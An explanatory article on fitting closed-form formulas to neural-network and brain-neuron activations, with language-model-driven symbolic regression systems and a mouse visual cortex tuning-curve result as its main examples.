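# Formulas proposed by language models for neuron and feature activations

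## What it means to fit a formula to an activation

Artificial neural networks are made of units called neurons, each of which turns its inputs into a single number. Researchers can record that number over thousands of inputs to the network, plot it against some property of those inputs, and look for a short formula that fits the resulting curve. Neuroscientists have done this with brain cells for decades. People devised the best-known formulas for both brains and artificial networks, and language models have only recently begun to propose some.

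### Neurons, features and tuning curves

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. This sum is its preactivation. The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the preactivation to get its activation, which it passes to later parts of the network. One common nonlinear function, the ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

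The difference between preactivations and activations matters for fitting. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to curved lines of one orientation. Its preactivation averages about −200, and its activation is above zero in 11% of cases. Most of the activations available for fitting are therefore zeros, while the preactivations still show how far below zero the neuron was for each of those images. The ReLU also turns a cosine-shaped preactivation into a row of humps separated by flat stretches, which needs a more complicated formula.

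A tuning curve, f(θ) = E[r | θ], plots a neuron's mean response r against one property θ of the input. In *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) cite David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats as the classic example. Many of these cells fire fastest when an edge has one orientation and more slowly as the edge turns away from it, so their tuning curves are bell-shaped. Cammarata and colleagues found similar tuning curves in InceptionV1, each centred on a different orientation of a curved line.

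The average hides different kinds of variation in brains and artificial networks. *Neuroscientific User Models* (2018) points out that a brain never responds to the same stimulus in the same way twice. An artificial network normally returns the same activation for the same input, so its average is taken over whatever else differs between inputs, such as brightness or texture.

Several neurons often encode a piece of information together. The activations of a thousand neurons on one input make a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction or a low-dimensional shape in that space that carries one piece of information. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe an example with two neurons whose tuning curves are sinusoidal and a quarter of a cycle apart. As the stimulus rotates, the point given by their two activations moves around a circle. One neuron's activation doesn't determine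 the angle, because its curve passes through most values twice per cycle, but the two activations together do. Features also have tuning curves, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) plots them beside those of neurons, using the same artificial drawings of curves for both.

### Choosing the form and adjusting the constants

A bell-shaped tuning curve has a standard formula:

f(s) = g · exp(−(s − p)² / 2w²) + o

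Here s is the stimulus, p the preferred stimulus, w the width of the bell, g its height and o the level far from the peak. This is a closed-form fit, meaning a formula built from standard functions, with a few constants that a computer adjusts to match measured values.

Fitting the formula takes two steps. A person or program first chooses the form of the equation, in this case a Gaussian bell on top of a flat level. A numerical optimizer then adjusts g, p, w and o to make the squared differences between formula and data as small as it can. The exponent 2 is part of the form, so the optimizer doesn't change it. Choosing the form is harder than adjusting the constants, which is mostly routine, because there are endless forms to try and no choice of constants can fix a poor one.

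Classical modelling takes a formula's form as given and estimates only its constants, as *Neural population models for EEG* explains. Symbolic regression, also called equation discovery, searches for both the form and the constants. Whatever suggests the form is called the proposer, and there are three kinds.

The oldest source of candidate formulas is a person with a hunch about the data. An evolutionary algorithm can also propose them, usually through genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas, alters and recombines them at random, and retains the ones that fit best. *LLM-ODE* (2026) lists genetic programming among the most widely adopted tools for finding equations. The newest source is a language model. In *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026), the model writes each candidate as a short Python function and leaves the coefficients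 blank for later fitting. Such a model usually works inside a search loop that scores its suggestions, and *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2026) says that most current methods confine it to the role of "equation proposer".

Language models have proposed fewer of these formulas than one might assume. Neuroscientists chose the Gaussian for orientation tuning. Neel Nanda and four co-authors worked out the sinusoids in small networks that do modular arithmetic, and two researchers at MIT proposed the helix for numbers inside language models. Those last two studies examined networks, but people supplied the equations. The clearest case of a language model proposing a formula comes from work on mouse visual cortex. According to The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI*, the model turned the Gaussian's fixed exponent into a free constant.

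In a better-known OpenAI project, GPT-4 wrote short English explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. These explanations contain no equations or constants to fit.

### Periods, frequencies and the Fourier transform

Several of the formulas in this field are sums of waves. A single wave over the whole numbers n has the form

x(n) = A · cos(2πn/T − φ)

The period T is the number of steps after which the wave repeats. The frequency is 1/T, the number of cycles per step. The phase φ shifts the wave sideways, and the amplitude A sets its height. Some papers instead give the frequency as an angle per step. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses w_k = 2πk/P for a network that adds numbers modulo P, where sums wrap around as on a clock face with P hours.

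Phase looks awkward to fit because it sits inside the cosine. A school identity moves it out:

A · cos(2πn/T − φ) = a · cos(2πn/T) + b · sin(2πn/T), where a = A cos φ and b = A sin φ

Once the period is fixed, the unknowns a and b are only multipliers, so ordinary linear regression finds their best values in one step. This is why papers often pair a sine with a cosine. A pair with the same period is a Fourier feature, and it encodes a number's position in that cycle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, used linear regression to fit the helix, which combines several Fourier features with a straight line. For the preactivations of single neurons, they left the sideways shift inside the cosine and used gradient descent, which improves the constants in many small steps.

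To find out which periods are present in the first place, researchers use the discrete Fourier transform. Given N values x(0), x(1), …, x(N − 1), it computes for each whole number k from 0 to N − 1

F(k) = (1/√N) · Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N), with the sum over n = 0, …, N − 1

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine of frequency k/N. The transform multiplies the data by each of them, point by point, and adds up the products. The sum is large if the data rise and fall at that frequency; otherwise the products mostly cancel. The squared size |F(k)|² is the power at frequency k/N, which corresponds to a period of N/k. When each number has a vector of activations instead of a single value, *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds up the power over all coordinates. With N = 1,000 numbers, a peak at k = 100 means a period of 10, but a peak alone does not establish that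 the cycle is in a form the network can use.

The transform only tests frequencies of the form k/N, where k is a whole number. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw a period-2 peak, which reflects the alternation between odd and even numbers, when they analysed 360 numbers in the language model GPT-J, but not when they analysed 361. This may be partly because k = 180 gives a frequency of exactly 1/2 with 360 numbers, while no k does with 361. Even a perfect odd–even alternation would then spread into neighbouring frequencies, and its peak would lose about a third of its height. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this sensitivity a limitation of their Fourier analysis and base their case for period 2 on later experiments.

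### Three claims a fit can support

A good fit can support three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the formula describes the measured curve, that it predicts activations on inputs not used in the fitting, and that the network uses the quantity the formula names.

For description the usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y stands for the measured values, ŷ for the formula's values and ȳ for the mean of the measurements. A perfect formula scores 1, and one that does no better than the mean scores 0. Nanda and colleagues fitted the output scores of their network, about 1.4 million numbers, with a weighted sum of five cosines. Five fitted weights were enough to explain 95% of the variance. That is a striking compression, though a high score can coexist with a bad miss in a small region, such as the tip of a narrow peak,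 because a few points add little to the sums.

A formula's predictions must be tested on data that played no part in the fit. Held-out data are measurements from the same conditions that the researcher sets aside before fitting and selection. Testing on them reveals when a formula has so many adjustable constants that it has only fitted the noise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix on 80% of the numbers from 0 to 99 and tested it on the other 20%. An out-of-distribution test is harder because it uses kinds of input that the fitted data did not contain, such as larger numbers, or photographs after a fit to line drawings. Some work on equation discovery now includes both kinds of test, and *SR-Scientist* also checks its equations on out-of-domain data. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring verbal explanations from GPT-4 might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe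 a correlation.

Correlations of this sort are easy to find. Many of the images that most excite the curve neuron in InceptionV1 are pictures of clocks, and "clock detector" would describe those images well. Cammarata and colleagues ruled out that description by tracing which parts of each image drove the neuron and by testing it on artificial curves without clocks. This established what makes the neuron respond, but a tuning curve doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the response. Kriegeskorte and Wei similarly warn that, in the study of brains, the tuning curve is a descriptive tool, and treating it as a mechanism draws attention away from everything else that shapes a neuron's activity.

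Researchers show that a network uses the information in an activation mainly through activation patching, in which they replace the activation while the network runs and observe the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites some of its activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", those activations carry information about the landmark. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment doesn't show what the network does with grammar or with the fact that the answer is a city.

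To test a fitted formula, the experimenter can vary this method by inserting the formula's value instead of the saved activation. Suppose the network is computing 40 + 5, and the experimenter replaces its internal representation of 40 with the formula's value for 12. If the score for "17" rises about as much as it does with the real activation for 12, then the formula has kept the information that the later layers use. A fair test also inserts rival fits, which is why Kantamneni and Tegmark compared their helix with polynomials.

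Inserting a value shows at most that it is sufficient. Testing whether it is necessary requires removing or corrupting it, and the two tests can disagree. If either of two components can produce the output alone, removing one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. If the output needs both, restoring only one in a corrupted run also changes nothing. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the frequencies in their formula reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

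Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result covers only the prompts in the experiment. A formula can pass on two-digit addition and still be the wrong account of what the same network does with division. The chapter on patching in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore overstates the method when it describes its results as "definitive causal claims".

### What whole numbers cannot settle

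Some questions about a formula stay open however good the data are. Take two waves, one with period 10 and the other with nine times its frequency:

cos(2πn/10) and cos(2π · 9n/10)

The wave cos(2πn/10) completes a cycle every 10 steps and cos(2π · 9n/10) every 1.11 steps, so their curves look very different. But 2π · 9n/10 equals 2πn − 2πn/10. When n is a whole number, 2πn is a whole number of full turns, which doesn't change the cosine, and neither does reversing the sign of the angle. The waves therefore agree at every integer. Both equal 0.809 at n = 1 and −0.309 at n = 3. They differ only between integers. At n = 0.5, for example, the slow wave is 0.951 and the fast one is −0.951.

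No experiment on integers can separate these formulas, because they give the same value at every integer, including held-out and larger ones. Patching fails too, since both formulas give the same value to insert. Adding sines does not help, because the fast sine equals the slow one with its sign flipped, and the fitted constant can change sign to compensate. On N equally spaced values, frequencies k and N − k always match in this way, so Nanda and colleagues, with P = 113, plotted only the first 56 frequencies. The ambiguity does little harm for a network that receives only whole numbers, and the convention is to report the slower wave. If the input is instead the orientation of an edge, the experimenter can always separate the formulas by measuring the activation at an angle in between.

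A fit also can't show that a wave repeats if the data cover only one cycle. Over the numbers 0 to 99, a wave of period 10 goes through ten cycles, but a wave of period 100 goes through only one. The formula for the longer wave implies that it has the same height at 137 as at 37, which no data from 0 to 99 can test, even if a random fifth of those numbers is held out. Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of low frequencies for their helix and included period 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. There is some reason to doubt the term's predictions from 100 onwards, because GPT-J's representations of numbers have a sharp break at exactly 100 along the direction in which they vary most.

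## How a language model proposes and revises formulas

A language model that proposes formulas usually works in a loop with an ordinary optimizer. The model writes a formula with blanks for the constants, the optimizer fits the constants, a program scores the result, and some of the better formulas go into the next prompt. Published systems differ mainly in how much of the search they leave to the model and in what information it gets about earlier attempts. Most of their tests use data from physics, biology or engineering. The next section covers the run on mouse neurons.

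### One turn of the loop

In *LLM-SR*, Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024) had the model write whole equations. Their prompt contains an instruction, a short description of the problem and its variables, the code that will fit and score each formula, and one or more earlier formulas to improve on. In the first round, the only earlier formula is a straight line.

Take an invented neuron that responds to the direction of an arrow in a picture. It is most active when the arrow points at 0°, and it responds more weakly to an arrow pointing the opposite way. Here are its mean activations for eight directions, together with two fits:

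| Direction | Measured | One cosine | Residual | Two cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 9.2 | 6.5 | +2.7 | 9.1 |
| 45° | 6.1 | 5.9 | +0.2 | 5.9 |
| 90° | 1.8 | 4.5 | −2.7 | 1.9 |
| 135° | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| 180° | 5.3 | 2.5 | +2.8 | 5.1 |
| 225° | 2.7 | 3.1 | −0.4 | 3.1 |
| 270° | 2.2 | 4.5 | −2.3 | 1.9 |
| 315° | 5.6 | 5.9 | −0.3 | 5.9 |

The straight line fits badly, with a mean squared error of 4.36. Suppose the model now writes this candidate:

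```
def activation(x, params):
    return params[0] + params[1] * cos(x)
```

The program specifies the formula's form and leaves its constants as placeholders. LLM-SR runs each candidate, discards any that crash or take too long, and passes the constants of the rest to a numerical optimizer. Here the optimizer sets the constants to 4.50 and 2.02. The error falls only to 3.50, and the formula explains 37% of the variance.

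LLM-SR's score is the negative of this error, −3.50. That number ranks the formula against its rivals but gives no hint about how to repair it. The residuals, which are the measured values minus the formula's values, are more useful. They alternate between about +2.7 and −2.7 every 90° and are close to zero in between, so the formula lacks something that goes through two cycles per turn. A model that receives these residuals, or a plot of them, might add a second cosine:

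```
def activation(x, params):
    return params[0] + params[1] * cos(x) + params[2] * cos(2 * x)
```

The optimizer now finds 4.50, 2.02 and 2.63. The error drops to 0.054 and the formula explains 99% of the variance.

LLM-SR then chooses which formulas to put in the next prompt. Always using the current best could leave the search stuck on one idea, so LLM-SR keeps several separate populations of formulas, called islands, and adds a formula to its island if it beats the best score there. For the next prompt it picks an island at random and draws two formulas from it, with a probability proportional to exp(s/τ) for a score s. A lower temperature τ makes the draw favour good scores more strongly. The two-cosine formula would be about 31 times as likely to be drawn as the one-cosine formula with τ = 1, but only 1.4 times as likely with τ = 10. Among formulas with the same score, LLM-SR favours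 shorter programs. The model then writes four new candidates, and the cycle repeats for about 2,500 rounds.

Repeated revision and the separate fitting of constants both matter. Shojaee and colleagues removed each in turn on a simulated oscillator, using GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones. They measured normalized error, which is 1 minus the fraction of variance explained, so lower is better. The error was 0.0000002 with the full loop, 0.10 without repeated revision, and 0.38 when the model had to write the constants itself. A current model might guess constants better, but there is little reason to use it for this, because an optimizer finds them more exactly and with little computation.

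### Plots and residuals as feedback

A language model can also work from a plot instead of numbers. In *Symbolic Regression with Multimodal Large Language Models and Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Harvey, Ruehle and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o an image of a curve and two earlier formulas, and asked it for a better one. Their opening example is a sine wave that fades out on both sides, c · exp(−bx²) · sin(ax). Even with a plain one-shot prompt, the model sometimes returned exactly this form. Mathematica's formula finder returned a polynomial of degree 19, which fits the curve over the plotted range but reveals almost nothing about it.

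On 20 randomly generated functions, the plot method found the exact expression for 13 and Mathematica found it for 8, though the plot method got a second run on the harder ones. A search with 25 formulas over 10 generations took about ten minutes and cost about 50 cents. Harvey and colleagues don't expect their method, whose first version was about 100 lines of code, to beat the best symbolic regression programs. Small errors are also hard to see in a plot, since an error of 1% of the curve's height is about as thick as the plotted line.

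Each such plot shows only one input variable. To handle several, Harvey and colleagues first train a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, in which every connection has its own adjustable curve of one variable. The language model proposes a formula for each curve, and another call to a language model simplifies the combined expression. The resulting formula describes the trained network, so any errors in the network's fit to the data carry over to it. A tuning curve has only one variable, so it doesn't require training a network first.

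Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RISR*, feed the residuals to the language model more directly. They trained a small separate network to compress the inputs, measurements, predictions and residuals into 16 vectors, which the language model receives alongside the text of the prompt. The language model itself stays unchanged. After it has helped find a good formula p(x), a second stage tries to repair what is left without any further calls to it. A trained scorer picks a correction h(x) from a menu built on eight simple functions, such as a sine, an exponential or a square, and applies it in one of two ways:

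p(x) + h(x)  or  p(x) · (1 + h(x))

For the arrow neuron, the additive correction h(x) = α · sin(bx + c) + β would supply the missing second cosine, because a sine with the right shift is a cosine. The program fits the constants and keeps the correction only if it lowers the error by more than 0.1%. It makes at most four attempts. The language model is therefore one of several sources of proposed terms in RISR, and the last terms of a formula may come from the scorer.

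Li and colleagues tested RISR on 129 problems with partly invented equations. They counted a problem as solved if the formula's predictions were within 1% of the true value on at least 95% of the test points. RISR solved 64% of the problems, more than the other methods they ran with the same language model. With a tolerance of 0.1%, it solved only 39%, which suggests that many of the solutions were close approximations rather than the exact formula. SR-Scientist provides the same information more simply, by letting its model run code to inspect the residuals.

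### Sharing the work with an evolutionary search

Language models are slower and more expensive at proposing formulas than PySR, a genetic-programming tool that doesn't use a language model. PySR stores each formula as a tree of operations, variables and constants, then randomly changes a node or swaps a branch with another formula. It occasionally simplifies the formulas, refits their constants and moves some of them between populations. PySR can try millions of formulas this way, but its search doesn't take into account what the variables mean.

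Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues added a language model to PySR in *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library*. After each round, their system, LaSR, gives the model the best and worst formulas and prompts it to describe what the good ones have in common. One description might be that sine terms help, which suggests a periodic pattern. LaSR stores these descriptions as "concepts". PySR still proposes most of the candidates, but LaSR replaces about 1% of its random changes with calls to the model, which rewrites a formula with some of the concepts in its prompt.

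PySR found 59 of 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and LaSR with the small model Llama 3 8B found 67. Grayeli and colleagues then retried the failures with more frequent calls to the language model, and finally with GPT-3.5, which brought the total to 72. That figure, used in their main comparison, appears to combine four configurations, and their introduction gives 66 instead. PySR gained nothing from retries, so the improvement is probably real, although a language model may simply have memorized textbook equations. The concepts themselves deserve less trust, since Grayeli and colleagues warn that a quirk in the data can make a concept useful to the search but misleading to a scientist who reads it.

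*Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-PySR, in which the language model chooses only the variables, the operators, any transformed inputs and the maximum size of a formula. PySR then proposes formulas within those limits, and fixed numerical rules decide which ones to keep. For the arrow neuron, a sensible plan would allow addition, multiplication and cosines. A bad plan can rule out the right formula. If it allowed only polynomials, PySR would never find the two cosines, however long it ran.

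Xie and colleagues compared this arrangement with several others on 74 equations from the AI-Feynman collection, which comes from the same lectures. All the language-model systems used GPT-5.1. Accuracy here is the fraction of test predictions within 10% of the true value. The figures are means over the 74 equations, with the standard deviation after the ±:

| Task of the language model | Accuracy | Normalized error | Tokens per equation |
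|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the search (LLM-PySR) | 0.958 ± 0.165 | 0.034 | 91,273 |
| Plans, then judges PySR's formulas | 0.952 ± 0.183 | 0.030 | 102,527 |
| None (PySR alone) | 0.922 ± 0.237 | 0.104 | none |
| Writes the formulas in the same pipeline | 0.892 ± 0.259 | 0.387 | 449,627 |
| Writes the formulas in LLM-SR | 0.892 ± 0.270 | 0.051 | 2,208,135 |
| Writes the formulas in DrSR, a similar system | 0.665 ± 0.385 | 0.169 | 2,835,147 |

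The clearest result is that LLM-PySR used 4.1% as many tokens as LLM-SR, because a plan is much shorter than many programs. The comparison isn't quite even, since LLM-SR ran with its default of 2,500 samples and LLM-PySR with at most ten rounds, but these settings probably don't explain such a large gap.

The accuracy figures are less decisive, because with spreads this large the mean over 74 equations is uncertain by two or three percentage points. LLM-PySR's lead over plain PySR is therefore suggestive at best. Its lead over the version in which the model judges the formulas is negligible, and that version has the lower normalized error. Xie and colleagues conclude that models shouldn't decide which formulas to keep, and they cite LLM-PySR's smaller spread as evidence of stability. But the spreads in their summary are across equations, not repeated runs, so they don't show how stable either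 system is. The accuracy measure also gives full marks to any formula that tracks the true values within 10%, even if the formula is wrong.

Different measures can reverse a ranking. LLM-SR is less accurate than plain PySR by the 10% rule but has half its normalized error. The choice of measure may also explain a disagreement about two harder problems, bacterial growth and the stretching of aluminium. Shojaee and colleagues reported lower errors for LLM-SR than for every rival on both, while Xie and colleagues found that systems in which the model writes the formulas did very badly on them. Shojaee's group measured squared error, while Xie's counted predictions within 10%, and a formula can have a small average error even if it misses many small values by more than 10%.

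### A recipe for general coding agents

All these systems are purpose-built programs that call a language model at fixed points. *AUTOMODEL* (Virgolin, Desmond and colleagues, 2026) replaces the program with written instructions for general coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agent and the researcher first agree on the data, the score and a final check. The agent then fits a simple baseline to make sure the scoring works. In the main phase, it starts several sub-agents, assigns each a different family of formulas, and redirects them after every few attempts. The last phase applies the final check to the winning formula. The agents propose the formulas, but ordinary optimizers still fit the constants.

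The recipe's advantage is its flexibility. It produced formulas for galaxy counts, crop yields and tyre forces, and changes to equations inside simulators of the heart and of traffic. To test what the recipe contributes, Virgolin and colleagues ran the same agent three times with the galaxy data, the scoring code and only a generic instruction to improve the formula. Each session stopped after 40 to 65 minutes, having used less than half of its token budget. Only one found a new and physically sensible formula that beat the best human one on both versions of the data, and its margins were smaller than automodel's. Virgolin and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence, because the recipe forces the agent to keep going. Three sessions on one problem are weak evidence, but the explanation is consistent with how early the sessions stopped.

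The heart example shows a subtler failure. An agent proposed a modification with a new constant, and it passed the automatic consistency check. A researcher then found that the new constant had exactly the same effect as one already in the model. This can easily happen with tuning curves too. A formula that multiplies an amplitude by a separate "gain" has one more constant than one with the amplitude alone, but it describes the same set of curves.

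### Charging for complexity

A search that scores formulas only by their error will tend towards longer ones, because adding a term can never worsen the best fit to the same data. For the arrow neuron, a sum of waves with eight constants passes exactly through all eight points, so it fits the noise too. A search therefore needs some way to decide whether a reduction in error justifies a longer formula.

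PySR keeps the best formula it has found at each level of complexity. This list is known as a Pareto front. Complexity is usually the number of nodes in the formula's tree, where every constant, variable and operation counts as one. To choose from the list, PySR calculates for each formula j how much the error fell compared with the next simpler one, per added node:

score_j = −ln(loss_j / loss_(j−1)) / (complexity_j − complexity_(j−1))

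The formula with one cosine has 6 nodes and the one with two cosines has 13. If no formula of intermediate size is on the list, the second cosine scores ln(3.50/0.054)/7, or about 0.60. A third wave, sin(3x), would bring the formula to 20 nodes and cut the error from 0.054 to 0.020, a reduction of more than 60%. The third wave scores only 0.14, so the rule selects the formula with two cosines.

This rule is a rough guide. A formula that fits every point has zero error and therefore an infinite score, so the rule wrongly favors the one with eight constants. Node count is also a poor measure of readability, since sin(sin x) and x + 2 have the same number of nodes. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) used PySR to describe how the small language model Llama-3.2-1B adds three-digit numbers. The correct formula, x₀ + x₁, was on the Pareto front, but the rule selected a longer one with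 reciprocals and a sine. They attribute the extra terms to systematic errors in the model's arithmetic, but the terms may merely fit a few wrong answers.

The description length is a more principled penalty. It treats a formula as a way to compress the data and adds up the information needed to state the formula, its constants and the remaining errors. Virgolin and colleagues used this version for the galaxy counts:

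DL = −ln L(θ̂) + Σ [½ ln I_jj + ln|θ̂_j|] − (k/2) ln 3 + n ln c + Σ ln|integers|

The first term measures the misfit, where L(θ̂) is the probability of the data under the fitted formula. The next two measure the information needed to specify the k constants. I_jj measures how sharply the fit worsens when constant j changes, so a constant that needs many digits adds more than one that can be rough. The last two terms measure the information needed to specify the formula's form, where n is the number of nodes and c is the number of different operators. Any whole numbers in the formula add to this amount. With five operators, each node adds ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

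Two formulas that Claude agents proposed for the number of galaxies of each mass show the trade-off between fit and simplicity. Both are compared with a formula by the astronomer Mariangela Bernardi and colleagues, which has a complexity of 23. On one version of the data, a proposed formula with a complexity of 13 fits worse by 9.2 nats, but its description length is still 23.5 nats shorter because it is so much simpler. On another version, it fits far worse and its description length is 76.3 nats longer. The other proposed formula, with a complexity of 19, has a shorter description length than the older formula on both versions, by 36.5 and 15.7 nats. Refitting the older formula's published constants would reduce the 36.5-nat difference by 14 nats.

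### Why the winner needs a fresh test

Penalties of this kind increase with a formula's length, but they don't account for how many other formulas the search tried and rejected, which is often thousands.

Suppose 100 formulas are equally good and their validation scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. If the chance errors are independent, the highest-scoring formula will on average look 2.5 points better than it is. With 2,500 formulas, the overestimate grows to about 3.5 points. This happens even though the optimizer never used the validation data, because choosing the highest score favors formulas whose scores were raised by chance. When the scores also go into later prompts, the search similarly adapts to chance features of the validation set.

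The remedy is to hold out a third set of data until the search is over. Xie and colleagues used 250 measurements of each equation to fit formulas and 250 to guide the search, and reported results on the rest. Virgolin and colleagues require a final check even when the score includes a complexity penalty. They add that the check is no longer independent evidence if a disappointing result leads to more searching.

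A proposed formula's advantage can shrink on data that wasn't used to fit or choose it. In one example, a GPT-5 agent proposed a formula for the sideways force on a tyre. Compared with the industry's standard formula, it reduced the error by 12.0% on the fitting data, 17.8% on the validation data used to choose it, and 6.3% on the untouched test data. Luck in the selection may account for part of the drop, but the test data also came from a heavier load than any in the fitting or validation data, so part of it may reflect the difficulty of extrapolating. In a traffic example from the same study, the search chose a correction for each of five classical formulas. On later data from the same road, four of the corrections reduced the error and one increased it by 2.3%.

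This problem is larger for a researcher fitting tuning curves, because a recording may contain thousands of neurons and the search may pick the best formula separately for each one.

### Formulas for a whole layer, without a language model

A tuning curve reduces a neuron's inputs to one property. SymTorch, the library by Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, attempts the harder task of recording all the inputs and outputs of a part of a network and using PySR to find formulas that connect them. No language model proposes the formulas, but one experiment used SymTorch to try to describe a language model.

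Tan and colleagues replaced the MLP in three of the 28 layers of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B with formulas. An MLP is the block of ordinary neurons in each layer. Each one receives 1,536 numbers per token, passes them through 8,960 neurons, and outputs 1,536 numbers. PySR can't search for formulas with 1,536 inputs, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The team therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and kept 32 directions for the inputs and 8 for the outputs. PySR then searched for eight formulas per MLP, one for each output direction. The search for all three MLPs took seven to eight hours on a laptop.

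They measured the damage in perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

| Version of the three MLPs | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.62 | – |
| Original, with inputs and outputs compressed | 13.73 | 3.11 |
| Formulas between the compressed inputs and outputs | 13.76 | 3.14 |
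| Output set equal to input | 17.59 | 6.97 |

Nearly all of the damage comes from the compression. The formulas add only 0.03, about 1% of the total. The directions with the most variance evidently don't contain everything the rest of the network uses, and no formula limited to those directions can restore what the compression removed. A better formula search, with or without a language model, would improve the result by at most 0.03 unless it also found better directions.

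The 0.03 increase in perplexity doesn't prove that PySR found the functions the MLPs compute. It would help to compare the formulas with a linear map from the same 32 numbers to the same 8. If the linear map did about as well, the formulas' nonlinear terms would add little. The test also may not have been independent, because the main text describes fitting the formulas on training text, while the appendix describes fitting them on the validation text used to measure these perplexities. On the training text, the formulas again raised perplexity by 0.03 more than compression alone did.

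Formulas are much easier to recover when a network is limited to a few dimensions from the start. Tan and colleagues also trained networks to predict how particles move under four known force laws. Each pair of particles exchanges a "message", a list of numbers that should come to represent the force between them. When a message had only two numbers, matching the two components of a force in a plane, PySR recovered the correct form of the law in all eight cases, two for each law. When a message had 100 numbers and PySR used the two most important ones, it recovered the correct form in four of the eight.

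## A new tuning curve for neurons in mouse visual cortex

*Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery*, a 2025 preprint from Kenneth Harris's lab at University College London, presents a new equation for how neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex (V1) respond to gratings (patterns of parallel stripes). A language model wrote the equation, and people then worked out why it mattered.

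### Two measurements that disagreed

In these experiments the stripes drift across a screen, so each grating has a direction as well as an orientation. A typical V1 neuron responds most to one direction, less to the opposite one, and little to those in between. The traditional equation therefore has two Gaussian bells, half a turn apart:

f(θ) = o + g₁ · exp(−d₁² / 2w²) + g₂ · exp(−d₂² / 2w²)

Here d₁ is the angle between the grating's direction θ and the neuron's preferred direction, and d₂ is the angle between θ and the opposite direction. This "double Gaussian" has separate heights, g₁ and g₂, for its two bell curves, as *Bayesian estimation of orientation and direction tuning captures parameter uncertainty* explains. People chose this form, and it describes single neurons fairly well.

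The problem appears when many such neurons are considered together. As a grating turns through a full circle, the mean responses of N neurons trace a closed loop in N-dimensional space. The angle alone gives the position on the loop, but the loop can bend through many dimensions. Principal component analysis measures this bending by finding the variance along each of a set of directions, called components. These variances, listed from largest to smallest, form the population's variance spectrum.

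In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded thousands of neurons in mouse V1 and found that the variance of the nth principal component of their responses follows a power law, n^(−α). The exponent α was close to 1 for natural images and larger for stimuli that vary in fewer ways. For gratings it was about 4, so the 20th component had a sixteenth of the variance of the 10th. Gaussian tuning curves, the standard equation for single neurons, predict a far steeper decline, with almost no variance after the first several components. The Gaussian was therefore wrong in some way that was hard to see in individual neurons.

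### A search that took 45 minutes

Harris's lab gave the problem to a language model in a loop much like LLM-SR's. Each candidate was a short Python program that predicted a neuron's response to a grating, and it was scored on how well it fit the recorded tuning of single cells. The prompt contained earlier programs, their scores, and plots showing where their curves departed from the data.

Harris (2025) reports that the model explained in code comments how it had used these plots to improve the equations. Such comments are weak evidence by themselves that it used the plots this way, since a language model can write a plausible reason for a change it made for a different reason.

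The run lasted 45 minutes, evaluated a few hundred equations and used $8.25 of tokens, according to the lab's account in The Transmitter. The score covered only single neurons, and although the researchers already knew that smooth tuning curves can't produce a high-dimensional population code, they hadn't told the model. The search therefore couldn't adapt its equations to the population's spectrum, which makes the spectrum a much better test of the result than another score on single cells.

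### The equation and its exponent

The winning equation kept the general plan of the Gaussian and added a few features. The most important one replaced the exponent 2 with a free constant p. For a single peak at θ₀, this gives

f(θ) = o + g · exp(−(|θ − θ₀| / w)^p)

Scientists in other fields call this function a stretched exponential, and The Transmitter describes it as new to neuroscience. Setting p = 2 gives the Gaussian, apart from a rescaled width, so the model proposed a family of curves that includes the old one. The optimizer could fit p for each neuron along with the other constants.

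The value of p controls the shape of the peak. In the table below, each curve has the same height at its peak and falls to half that height at the same distance. The third column gives the height at one tenth of that distance, and the last column gives the exponent of the variance spectrum for a population of such neurons:

| p | Shape at the peak | Height close to the peak | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|
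| 0.5 | Cusp, infinitely steep on both sides | 0.80 | 3 |
| 1 | Corner, where a finite slope abruptly reverses | 0.93 | 4 |
| 1.5 | Looks rounded, but the curvature is infinite | 0.98 | 5 |
| 2 | Gaussian, smooth | 0.99 | None: faster than any power |

The lab's descriptions give two thresholds for p, each for a different property. The Transmitter reports that spiky, cusp-like peaks develop when p drops below 1, where the sides become infinitely steep at the top. The mathematical result about populations holds for every p below 2. Between 1 and 2, the slope passes through zero at the top without a jump, so no corner is visible, but the slope changes infinitely fast there. A curve with p = 1.5 could easily be mistaken for a Gaussian by eye.

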